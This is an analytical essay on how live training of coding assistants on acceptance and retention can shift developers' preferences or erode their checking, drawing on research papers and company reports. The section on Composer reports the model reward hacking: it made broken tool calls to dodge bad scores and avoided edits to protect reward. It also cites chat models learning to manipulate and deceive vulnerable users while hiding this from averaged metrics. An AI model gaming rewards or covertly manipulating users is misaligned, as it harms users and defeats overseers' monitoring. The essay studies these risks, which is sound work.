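No single measure is enough to distinguish a change in taste from a loss of care, but together they can help. Slow reading, few later edits and handwritten code that has become more compact would suggest a change in taste, while fast reading, more bugs and unchanged handwritten code would suggest a loss of care. The original method learns only from what the system showed and what the user chose, so a designer would need to add these signals to the choice model before training the estimator.

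### When retention replaces acceptance

*Reading Between the Lines* warns that accepting first and checking later inflates the acceptance rate, and recommends measuring how many accepted suggestions survive for a set time, such as ten minutes. But this doesn't solve the identification problem, because survival also depends on both taste and care.

Suppose the developer checks an accepted line with probability q and, if she checks it, removes or rewrites it with probability r. The line then survives with probability 1 − qr. If q is 0.8 and r is 0.5, 60% of accepted lines survive. If she comes to like the idiom and r falls to 0.25, 80% survive. If her taste stays the same but she checks half as often, q falls to 0.4 and 80% also survive.

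Retention also reflects other people's preferences. A colleague may rewrite a line during review, or an automatic formatter may change it when the programmer saves the file. The longer the designer waits before measuring retention, the more the reward reflects the team's rules rather than the programmer's own taste. That may be an improvement if the aim is good code, but it makes the programmer's preferences harder to estimate.

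If the reward counts retained characters, the length of an idiom also matters. The four-line loop in the opening example has 78 characters, not counting line breaks, and the compact form has 52. If both survive at the same rate, the loop gets 50% more reward for doing the same job. Rewarding the chance of acceptance can instead favour shorter suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues showed how using acceptance to choose between suggestions could rank partial completions above complete blocks of code. Replacing acceptance with retained characters could therefore change the direction in which a policy is rewarded for shifting developers' tastes.

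### An illustrative example with two idioms

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the penalty depends on the baseline. It treats the chance of acceptance as the value of a suggestion, setting aside the identification problem for now.

A developer starts by accepting idiom A with probability 0.6 and idiom B with probability 0.4. Her chance of accepting B rises by 0.1 each period the assistant suggests it, while her chance of accepting A stays fixed. The table covers six periods.

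| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from always showing A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Reward from always showing B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| B's gain over its initial value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A myopic policy shows A every time, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. A policy trained on the six-period total shows B, because the loss in the first two periods is smaller than the later gain. No mixture of the two idioms gives a total above 3.9.

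The designer now subtracts a penalty for moving away from the developer's initial preferences. The distance D is 1.5 for always showing B and 0 for always showing A. With a penalty weight of w, B scores 3.9 − 1.5w and A still scores 3.6, so A wins if the weight is above 0.2. This threshold rises with the horizon. Over seven periods, B scores 4.9 and A scores 4.2 before the penalty, and D for B is 2.1, so the weight has to exceed one-third. A weight that is large enough for a policy trained on one horizon may therefore be too small for a policy trained on a longer one.

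The result changes if the developer would have moved to B at the same pace without the assistant, perhaps because her colleagues were moving too. Her baseline chances are then the same as under the policy, 0.4, 0.5 and so on up to 0.9, so D is 0 and the penalty has no effect at any weight. The assistant could then do better by following her, showing A for two periods and B for the remaining four, which would earn 4.2.

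A third possibility is that the designer can't observe anyone without an assistant, so takes the baseline from other developers, who already accept B with probability 0.7. They would accept 4.2 suggestions over six periods, compared with her 3.9, so D is −0.3. Subtracting this negative D gives B a score of 3.9 + 0.3w, so the policy that shifts her preferences gets a bonus instead of a penalty. If the same group accepts A with probability only 0.3, the designer will also penalize always showing A, because D is 1.8, even though that policy doesn't change her tastes.

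The developer's behaviour is identical in all three cases, and only the comparison differs. The designer also faces the identification problem again when explaining why B's chance rose by 0.1 each period, because every number above would be the same if the developer liked B no better and had only checked it less.

### When the designer knows the preferences

Even if the designer solved the identification problem and knew exactly how every policy would change every developer, it would still be unclear which changes to penalize. Carroll and colleagues examine this question in their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions.

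The method starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. A dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, each with its own reward function, so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

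In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer, but if he does become one, he will always want to see them. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under all the preferences a person could come to have. Adding up Bob's reward at each moment doesn't resolve the ambiguity satisfactorily. The first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores 100, so over more than two steps the policy with the highest total reward turns him into a believer.

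In another example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue, even for times when she is tired. Many people would think the nudges acceptable and the conspiracy theories not, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike.

The same can happen with code. One team might come to like a new feature of its programming language that makes its work easier, while another might come to like a library that the assistant's vendor sells. If the acceptance figures are the same for both teams, a shift penalty can't penalize one change without penalizing the other.

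In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about the training horizon for a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences and no way to return to the first. If the average reward after influencing someone is higher than the best available without influence, a long enough horizon makes influence the best policy. In the two-idiom example, influence ties at five periods and is the best policy from six on. But a short horizon can hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a policy trained over a short horizon will choose it, while one trained over a longer horizon may not. A code suggestion that looks right at a glance but contains a bug poses the same risk.

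### Eight objectives and one language upgrade

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change. To apply them to code, suppose a team has decided to adopt a newer version of its programming language. Idiom A is the old way of writing something, idiom B is the new way, and the numbers come from the two-idiom example. The developers want to become comfortable with B, but for now they accept A more often, and that would not change without the assistant.

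| Objective | Preferences that score each suggestion | Form it favours for the team | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the developers have at that moment | New | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those they have at the end | New | Ignores what they wanted before the shift |
| Initial reward | Those they had at the start | Old | Locks in early preferences |
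| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the system | Old | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the policy may not alter their course | Old | May rule out nearly everything useful |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step at a time | Old | Can still influence people, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Someone must decide which preferences are right |
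| ParetoUD | All that the developers could come to have | Depends on the meaning of "inaction" | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing under every set of preferences a person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any policy if another is better under some of those preferences and at least as good under the rest. It is meant to allow influence that nobody would object to, before or after the change.

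The result depends on what the team counts as doing nothing. If it means offering no suggestions, both forms pass, since even a 40% chance of a useful line is better than none. Developers would rate the old form higher by their starting preferences and the new form higher by their later ones, so ParetoUD can't choose between them. If doing nothing means keeping the current assistant, which offers the old form, the new form fails because, by the developers' starting preferences, it is worth 2.4 over six periods and the old form is worth 3.6.

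Only real-time reward and final reward favour the new form without further decisions by the designer. This is only a weak reason to prefer them, because both would favour it just as strongly for a team that had voted against the upgrade. The cautious objectives protect that team, but they also stop the team that asked for the upgrade from getting it.

The 2022 penalty scores each item by current, initial and natural preferences, which are three of the eight. With equal weights, as in the original experiment, the new form averages 2.9 and the old form 3.6, so an assistant trained this way would favor the old form even when a team wants to switch to the new one.

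Training an assistant on acceptance over a long horizon comes closest to optimizing real-time reward, because developers judge each suggestion with the preferences they have when they see it. Training on retention moves that judgment later. This makes little difference if retention is measured after ten minutes, but measuring it after several months brings the objective closer to final reward, where developers judge old suggestions with preferences that the assistant has helped to form.

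Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a tradeoff between caution and making difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. The paper's examples are deliberately simple. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real developers.

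### Preferences about preferences

The difference between the two teams is that one wants its preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, directly criticize the 2022 penalty on this basis. They find its reasoning promising but its execution lacking, because it measures shifts against a random slate and doesn't account for whether the user welcomes them. In their view, analysing what caused a shift can't show whether it was welcome.

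A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. Ashton and Franklin distinguish this from a conative preference, which concerns what a person will want in the future. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They may welcome learning but object to manipulation, even when they know it is happening.

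The developers on the upgrading team have a conative preference for the new syntax, but they might also care how they come to like it. They might accept learning it from examples with short explanations, but not from an assistant that silently stopped offering the old form. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that can predict how a recommendation would change someone could ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch.

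Consent is easier to obtain for code than for films because teams already write down some of what they want. They can record the language version in a project file and the forms they are trying to adopt in a style guide. A designer could use these documents to set the safe shift. If the team asked to move from 0.4 to 0.9 over six periods, that course would become the baseline, D would be 0, and the penalty would apply only to changes beyond the team's request. The 2022 framework allows this because it lets the designer decide which courses of preference to trust.

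Relying on such wishes has limits. A style guide may express what the team lead wants, while the other developers would rather keep the old form. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so a developer who vaguely wishes she liked the new syntax may have good reason to reject it the day before a deadline. People can also be wrong about whether they will be glad to have changed. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A team can likewise ask for a language version and later regret it.

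Ashton and Franklin themselves also warn that a system that respects meta-preferences could try to change those too, and then shift people's ordinary preferences with their approval. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary ones but leave open how easily a system could alter them. For example, a team that has worked with an assistant for a year might well write its next style guide around the assistant's habits.

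Nobody seems to have rebutted their criticism directly, and the later work moves toward it. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a DR-MDP can express preferences about influence only indirectly. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another, so that a developer's preferences in January could assign a value to coming to like the new syntax. Carroll and Ashton also co-wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which proposes judging manipulation by four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. By its definition, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Long-horizon training on acceptance creates such an incentive in the two-idiom example, whether or not the team wants to move. The team's agreement matters for the other three criteria, especially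 covertness.

Even then, a team that agrees to a change in its taste has not agreed to check code less carefully. The upgrading team asked to become comfortable with the new syntax, but its acceptance rate would rise in the same way if the developers stopped reading the code. A designer who used the team's request as the baseline and acceptance as the measure would therefore exempt both changes from the penalty. To exempt only the change the team asked for, the designer would need data on whether developers read the suggestions, how they later edit them, or what they write without the assistant.

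## What companies report about training on acceptance and retention

Only the companies that run coding assistants hold the logs a designer would need, and several have described what they record and reward. These accounts are first-hand, but the companies wrote most of them partly to promote their products, and nobody outside the companies has checked the figures. Many of the figures are relative changes reported without the underlying numbers.

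Academic research doesn't fill the gap. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, reports that researchers who train completion models usually derive the reward from reference code, the code that was actually at that place in the file. The reference stays the same whatever the model does, so a model can't raise this reward by changing developers' preferences. It can still exploit the reward in other ways, such as by writing extra lines of code, and *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) adds a reward term for length for this reason.

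### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The simplified reward from the opening section (0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection, 0 for showing nothing) makes a suggestion worth showing when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company can set this threshold wherever it likes. If an acceptance earns 1 − k and a rejection costs k, the expected reward is

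(1 − k)p − k(1 − p) = p − k,

so the threshold is k.

GitHub once used a separate filter for the same purpose. Jain cites a programmer who took Copilot's plugin apart in 2022 and found a small model with 11 inputs, including whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's team guesses that the score was the chance of acceptance. Instead of using a separate filter, the team trained Tab itself to withhold some suggestions.

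Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that requires on-policy data, meaning data produced by the model version being trained. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update, and one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The model that Cursor made its default in September 2025 showed 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before. The acceptance rate rose because they rejected fewer. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions, of which developers accepted 30 and rejected 70. The new one would show 79, of which they would accept 30 and reject 49. The simple reward would more than double, from 5 to 10.25, although the number of accepted suggestions hadn't changed. Developers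 would still benefit from fewer interruptions.

GitHub reports a similar pattern for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code as well as new text at the cursor. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* compares each of three 2025 releases with the model it replaced. The last column of the table multiplies the two changes before it.

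| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release led developers to accept more suggestions. GitHub had planned the May reduction because developers had complained of too many suggestions. After each of the three releases, developers hid suggestions from the screen 17.5% to 25.6% less often, which supports the view that they found the feature less annoying.

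Showing fewer completions can also reduce how much code developers get from them. De Moor and colleagues tested a model that decides whether to generate a completion, with about 3,500 Kotlin developers. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 2.4%. JetBrains treats that share as its main measure of quality. According to *Mellum* (2025), it also used both measures to judge its own completion model, which makes it harder to mistake showing fewer completions for an improvement.

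### What a display threshold hides

A threshold makes preferences harder to estimate. The developer from the opening example accepted the compact form 20% of the time in her first month, so showing it to her earned an average reward of −0.05. A policy that maximized the reward would stop showing it. If her colleagues then persuaded her to prefer compact code, the log of suggestions would contain no record of the change.

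In practice, the policy keeps some randomness, so the compact form still appears occasionally. Suppose the form would fit in 1,000 places a month and the policy shows it in ten of them. She would accept about two if her acceptance rate were still 20%, and about four if it had doubled. Chance alone could easily produce that difference from one month to the next.

The log can also indicate a change that never happened. Suppose the developer accepts the compact form in half of the short, simple cases and in one-eighth of the longer ones, and the short cases make up a fifth of the total. Her overall acceptance rate is

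0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2.

If the policy shows the form in every case, the log will record 20%. Once the policy has learned to withhold the form in the longer cases, the log will record 50%, even though her responses haven't changed. An estimator that accounts for the length of each case can correct this error, but it can't detect whether her response to the longer cases changes after the policy stops showing the form in them.

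De Moor's team at JetBrains had to switch off the existing filters to collect data for new ones, because developers would otherwise have judged only the suggestions those filters let through. This made the product seriously worse for users, so the team had much less data for training the filter than for training the model that triggers completions.

A gentler remedy is to show a small random sample of the suggestions that the policy would withhold. Under the simple reward, a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15. If Cursor showed one such suggestion for every thousand requests, it would collect 400,000 responses a day. That is enough to estimate how developers respond on average, but very few responses would come from each developer, and Carroll and colleagues' method forecasts a user's preferences from her own history. One advantage of withholding suggestions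 is that they can't change a developer's taste if she never sees them.

### GitHub's rewards and the move to retained characters

GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to optimize for accepted-and-retained characters as well. A later model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The same update cut suggestion latency by 35%. Some of the gain may have come from speed rather than from better code, because a faster suggestion is more likely to arrive before the developer has typed something else.

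The next problem was that an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote long completions with too many comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores. GitHub doesn't explain which part of the reward caused this. A reward for retained characters would encourage it, because a comment adds length, can't break the program, and gives the developer little reason to delete it. GitHub responded by penalizing unnecessary comments.

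GitHub also deliberately uses the reward to promote some idioms. It rewards completions for being correct, relevant and helpful, and its definition of "helpful" includes preferring modern APIs (the functions that libraries offer to other programs). It had already trained the model on nearly 10 million repositories chosen partly for modern, idiomatic code, and it uses a language model to mark down suggestions that call outdated functions.

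GitHub gives extra reward to suggestions that use modern APIs, which most developers would probably welcome, since outdated functions may eventually stop working. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues' later paper calls a privileged reward, where the designer selects the preferences that count. A shift penalty based on developers' initial preferences would take reward away from those same suggestions. To avoid the conflict, GitHub would have to include the move to modern APIs in the baseline, and somebody at the company would have to decide which new forms qualify.

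For next edit suggestions, the reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades each suggestion against written criteria, which GitHub's staff revise as they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. GitHub does not describe rewarding each live acceptance in either case, as Cursor does for Tab. Acceptance instead helps GitHub decide which models to release. It trains dozens of next-edit candidates a month and tests the most promising on a small percentage of live requests, comparing acceptance, hiding and delay. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025, and none did well enough to replace the May model.

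### Composer and the reward for lasting edits

Cursor has extended live training from completions to Composer, an agent model that edits files and runs commands at a developer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that can produce a new version every five hours. The company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The agent also became 10.3% faster, so speed may again explain part of the improvement.

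In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor measured quality in April 2026 when testing changes to the software around the model. The company calculated a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code that remained after fixed intervals. It also had a language model read the developer's reply. Cursor took moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent had done its job, and pasting an error report as a sign that it hadn't.

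Composer learned to earn reward in ways Cursor hadn't intended. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a request to read a file. The model learned to avoid a bad score by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Avoiding risky edits is similar to a completion model showing fewer suggestions, because a larger share of the edits will last if the model attempts only safe ones.

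Jackson and colleagues argue that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking but also makes hacks easier to catch, because a hack that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy real users with work to finish. They say each attempted hack then becomes a bug report. This argument fits the two cases above, which the company caught and fixed, but it fits habituation less well. A developer who has stopped checking the agent's code will delete less of it and complain less, so both of Cursor's measures will improve. She may report a bug later, but by then training may already have rewarded the model.

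Live feedback is less prominent in Cursor's other accounts of training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code that follows good engineering practice. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and doesn't mention live feedback. Cursor may still use it between major releases.

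### Whether a single update rewards changing developers

The formula that Jain gives for training Tab can be written more simply. Let s be a situation in which the model may make a suggestion, P(s) how often that situation occurs, and r(s) the model's average reward in it. The average reward overall is

J = Σ P(s) · r(s)

Jain defines the situation as the state of the user's codebase. A developer's taste and care also affect whether she accepts a suggestion, so it helps to count them as part of s. If the model can influence how often each situation occurs, a small change to the model affects the average reward in two ways:

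change in J = Σ P(s) · (change in r(s)) + Σ (change in P(s)) · r(s)

The sum with the change in r(s) is the model's gain from serving developers better as they are, and the sum with the change in P(s) is its gain from changing them. Cursor's formula omits the second sum because it treats P(s) as fixed.

Suppose 70% of developers accept the compact form 20% of the time and the other 30% accept it 60% of the time, for an average of 32%. If the model gets better at choosing where to offer the form, and both groups' acceptance rates rise by one percentage point, the average rises to 33%. If the model instead moves a tenth of all developers from the first group to the second, the average rises to 36%. A single update can detect and reinforce better choices about where to offer the form, but it has no term for the shift in preferences, even though that shift raises the average four times as much.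 A single update therefore gives the model no direct incentive to change anyone's preferences.

Shifts can happen without that incentive, as they did under the myopic policies in the 2022 simulation, and retraining can then amplify them. If a developer comes to accept the compact form more often because she sees it so much, that form will get more reward in the next update, two hours later, and the model will show it more. This process strengthens forms that already get enough reward to be shown, but it doesn't make the model show an unpopular form for the sake of later reward. In the example with two idioms, a myopic policy never shows idiom B, so B has no chance to become popular.

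### How selection can bring the incentive back

A company that compares several models and keeps the best one adds another kind of optimization on top of the training updates. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the possible effects of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as its users' tastes. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner would not learn to act on it, which is usually the case with myopic training.

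One of their tests is a repeated game in which an agent cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting raises the current step's reward by half a point but lowers the next step's by a full point, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Training that counts only the present reward should nevertheless produce an agent that defects, and the researchers' basic algorithm almost always did.

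They then trained many such agents side by side. At regular intervals, a selection step replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Each agent's training was as myopic as before, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that had been cooperating was already receiving the benefits when the selection step compared scores, so it was copied. Shorter intervals between selections also made cooperation more common.

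Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. When they selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. They built the simulation so that showing users a topic always increased their interest in it. The experiment shows that selection can enlarge such a shift, but not that the shift occurs in real products.

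The recommender's audience changed as well, because users who liked what they saw came back more often than those who didn't. A coding assistant's acceptance rate could rise in the same way. If 100 developers see equally many suggestions, and half of them accept 40% while the other half accept 20%, the average is 30%. If 20 developers from the second group switch the assistant off, the average rises to 32.5%, even though no developer's taste, skill or care has changed.

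An A/B test also selects between policies. Suppose a company tests the two policies from the earlier example, one that always shows idiom A and one that always shows idiom B, which developers accept more often the more they see it. If the company counts acceptances over the whole test, B wins only if the test lasts at least six periods. If it counts only acceptances in the last period, B wins after four. A careful company might well want long tests and late measurements because they let the novelty of a new model wear off, but they also favor models that change the preferences of the developers testing them.

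If each developer stays with one candidate throughout, that candidate benefits from any change it causes in her. Sending each request to a candidate picked at random removes this advantage, because both candidates then serve the same changed developer. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy, which they call context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from whatever it had done there. This almost removed the problem in the simple tests but didn't work in the news recommender.

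JetBrains compares separate groups of users. GitHub says its tests cover a small percentage of requests, which could mean assignment by user or by request. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations, and GitHub is exploring next-edit suggestions that adapt to each developer. These plans would have the opposite effect to context swapping, because the same model would keep working with the same people, and training would later reward it for habits it had helped them form.

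Selection may not be necessary. In another of the experiments, a simple learner without a selection step came to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate in the good situations that its own cooperation had created, and this reinforced cooperation. A model that Cursor updates every two hours is also very similar to the version before it, so the acceptances it gets today may partly reflect habits that users formed last week from nearly identical suggestions.

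In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chat models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a company that looked only at averages could miss the manipulation.

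### What short feedback windows prevent

The effect is probably weak in today's products. Tab gets its reward when the developer accepts or rejects a single suggestion, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A habit that takes months to form therefore can't add to the reward for the suggestion that started it. Selection in companies is also much weaker than in the experiments. The agents in the repeated game learned to cooperate mainly in large populations with frequent selection, while GitHub tests dozens of candidates a month at most. Those candidates also differ in speed and accuracy, which probably affect acceptance far more than any influence the candidates have on developers' habits.

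Developers can respond to a new model while it is still being tested. The JetBrains model that controls when to generate a completion blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that users changed how they interacted with completions, which created more opportunities for completions. This may have been a temporary adjustment rather than habituation, but it still means that P(s), which Cursor's formula holds fixed, can change during a single experiment.

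Measurement windows are also getting longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours on their own, so that users judge a finished result instead of a single edit. De Moor's team asks how long a company should wait before measuring productivity, because short periods may capture only how much developers enjoy a tool. Longer windows would catch more of the bugs and rewrites that follow careless acceptance, but they would also reward a model more for lasting changes in the developer, whether or not she would approve of them.

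One could conclude that companies should keep training myopic and not add a penalty. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often favor having no incentive, because it leaves people free to change their minds for good reasons. A penalty on distance from initial preferences creates an incentive to preserve them. It is therefore a poor choice when the training loop creates no incentive to shift preferences, and easier to justify when long tests or tailored models create one.

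### Simulated users and live ones

Jackson and colleagues give another reason to doubt that Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method, which trains the policy entirely on simulated users, would suit a coding assistant. They find a developer's computer much easier to simulate than the developer, and they argue that any model of the user introduces error. Training on live responses avoids that error.

However, live responses can't replace the user model in a penalty. They show how developers behave with the assistant they have, but the penalty also depends on the baseline, which data from the current loop can't provide.

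A company could reduce the effect of errors in the user model by using it only for the penalty and using live responses for the main reward. If the estimated distance from the baseline is off by 0.1 and the penalty has a weight of one-third, the reward is off by about 0.03. Frequent updates should also help, because each version of the assistant differs only slightly from the one before, so the user model seldom has to predict responses to unfamiliar behaviour. In the 2022 simulation, the largest errors came from a policy that had shifted users' preferences a long way.

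But small changes can add up to a large shift. At two hours per round, Cursor could update Tab about 4,400 times a year. If each update raised acceptance of the compact form by a hundredth of a percentage point, comparing each version with the next would not detect the change, but the total after a year would be 44 points. The baseline therefore has to be tied to a fixed date or an outside standard rather than the previous version of the model.

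Composer 2's training uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Companies commonly use it to keep a model's outputs close to those of a reference model. It limits how much the model changes and does not directly limit shifts in the developer's preferences, though it may look like a penalty on such shifts. A model that never changed could still alter her taste by showing her the same idiom every day.

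### Where a penalty could enter

The most direct place is the reward for each suggestion. Let p be the developer's present chance of accepting it and b the chance she would have under the baseline. With a penalty weight of w, the expected reward under Cursor's simple formula becomes

p − 0.25 − w(p − b)

For the developer who now accepts the compact form 60% of the time, up from a baseline of 20%, the expected reward after the penalty is 0.35 − 0.4w, where w is the penalty's weight. The assistant would keep showing her the form unless w were above 0.875. Because Tab learns from one suggestion at a time, the penalty would act only after her preference had shifted. To prevent the shift, the policy would have to account for effects months ahead, and the company would need to train it on simulated developers to do that.

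The penalty wouldn't slow down the editor, since the company calculates rewards after the developer has responded. Data is a bigger obstacle, because the user model needs a long history for each developer, including the code she saw and what she wrote instead. JetBrains collects such code only from its own staff, and only for Kotlin. It doesn't put models trained on that code into its product, because they could memorize sensitive text and later output it. For everyone else, it relies on anonymized records of typing speed, previous actions and other measurements. De Moor and colleagues found that acceptances and rejections often depend on personal preference, and they think those records could help model it.

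Separate rewards for style would be simpler. Cursor already gives Composer 2 such rewards and adds new ones when its staff notice unwanted habits, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments. For Composer 2.5, it developed a more precise correction, which inserts a short hint where the model went wrong and then trains the model to behave without the hint as it would have with it. Hints could come from a team's style guide. This method would need no model of the developer, but it would control only the code that the assistant writes. It wouldn't measure whether the developer had changed, and whoever wrote the hints would be choosing the idiom for her.

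A company could also check for shifts before releasing a model by giving both groups in an A/B test the same assistant for a few weeks afterward. Any difference in how the groups responded to identical suggestions would be a lasting effect of the model they had tested. The company could then reject or investigate a candidate with a large effect. It wouldn't need to simulate developers, but it would have to keep each developer on one candidate during the test and use large groups. In JetBrains' filter tests, with 62 to 151 users per group, drops of 10% to 14% in the share of completed code were not statistically significant. The test with about 3,500 users could detect a drop of 2.4%. At GitHub's pace of dozens of candidates a month, only the finalists could be checked this way. If a finalist failed, the company would still need reading times and later edits to find out whether its testers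 had developed new preferences or stopped checking suggestions.

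## What usage logs show about habituation

In published usage logs, developers tend to accept more of an assistant's suggestions the longer they use it. The rise is only a few percentage points in the largest dataset, and it has at least six possible causes, some unrelated to habituation.

### Copilot's first year on the market

The best-known figures, now dated, come from *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), which analysed the logs of 934,533 people who used GitHub Copilot in roughly its first year on the market. Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive at the time. The paper charts acceptance rates over time, and ITPro's news report on the research, *GitHub*, gives the numbers. Developers accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months, 32.1% in the next three, and nearly 34% in the sixth month.

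In the acceptance model, the log-odds of pressing Tab are the developer's taste for the idiom plus the typing saved, minus the effort of checking. A rise in acceptance rate from 28.9% to 32.1% increases the log-odds by about 0.15, from −0.90 to −0.75. The developer in the earlier example began with a checking effort of 2.4. A drop to 2.25, or about 6%, would account for the whole rise without any change in taste. An increase in taste of 0.15 would fit equally well, and it would be hard to notice in person because her chance of choosing the compact form after reading both versions would only go from 27% to 30%.

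The average also doesn't show how the change is distributed across developers. If 8% of developers went from accepting 20% of suggestions to accepting 60%, and everyone else stayed the same, the average would rise by 3.2 percentage points, as it did for Copilot. A designer who saw only the average might decide the shift was too small to penalize, even though those developers had tripled their acceptance rate.

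### Six explanations for the rise

| Explanation | Pattern in the logs that would support it |
|---|---|
| A better model | New and long-standing users start accepting more on the same date, when a new version comes out |
| Users who leave | The rise disappears when researchers count only developers who stayed throughout |
| Skill in prompting | With the model unchanged, developers write clearer names and comments before a suggestion appears, and edit accepted code less |
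| Different tasks | Developers move to other languages or projects, and acceptance stays level within each |
| Less checking | Developers pause less before and after pressing Tab, whatever the idiom, and let more bugs through |
| Changed taste | Acceptance rises for some idioms only, and developers also use those idioms more with the assistant off |

Developers habituate to an assistant when they get better at prompting it, check its suggestions less, or change their tastes. The average acceptance rate could also rise because the model improves, some users leave, or the tasks change, even if every developer would still respond to a given suggestion as she did on her first day.

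Dohmke and colleagues have some evidence that departing users don't explain the rise. They report that even with individual fixed effects, which compare each developer only with herself, the number of accepted suggestions still grows with time since first use when the number of suggestions shown is held constant. They don't print the estimates from that check.

Their figures on experience also suggest that the loss of experienced developers doesn't fully explain the increase. They grouped developers by how active they had been on GitHub before using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active fifth 26.2%, so the average would rise if experienced developers quit sooner. But even if everyone outside the least active fifth had quit, the rate would have been 31.9%, which is still below 32.1%. Developers who accept few suggestions for reasons other than experience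 may also have left.

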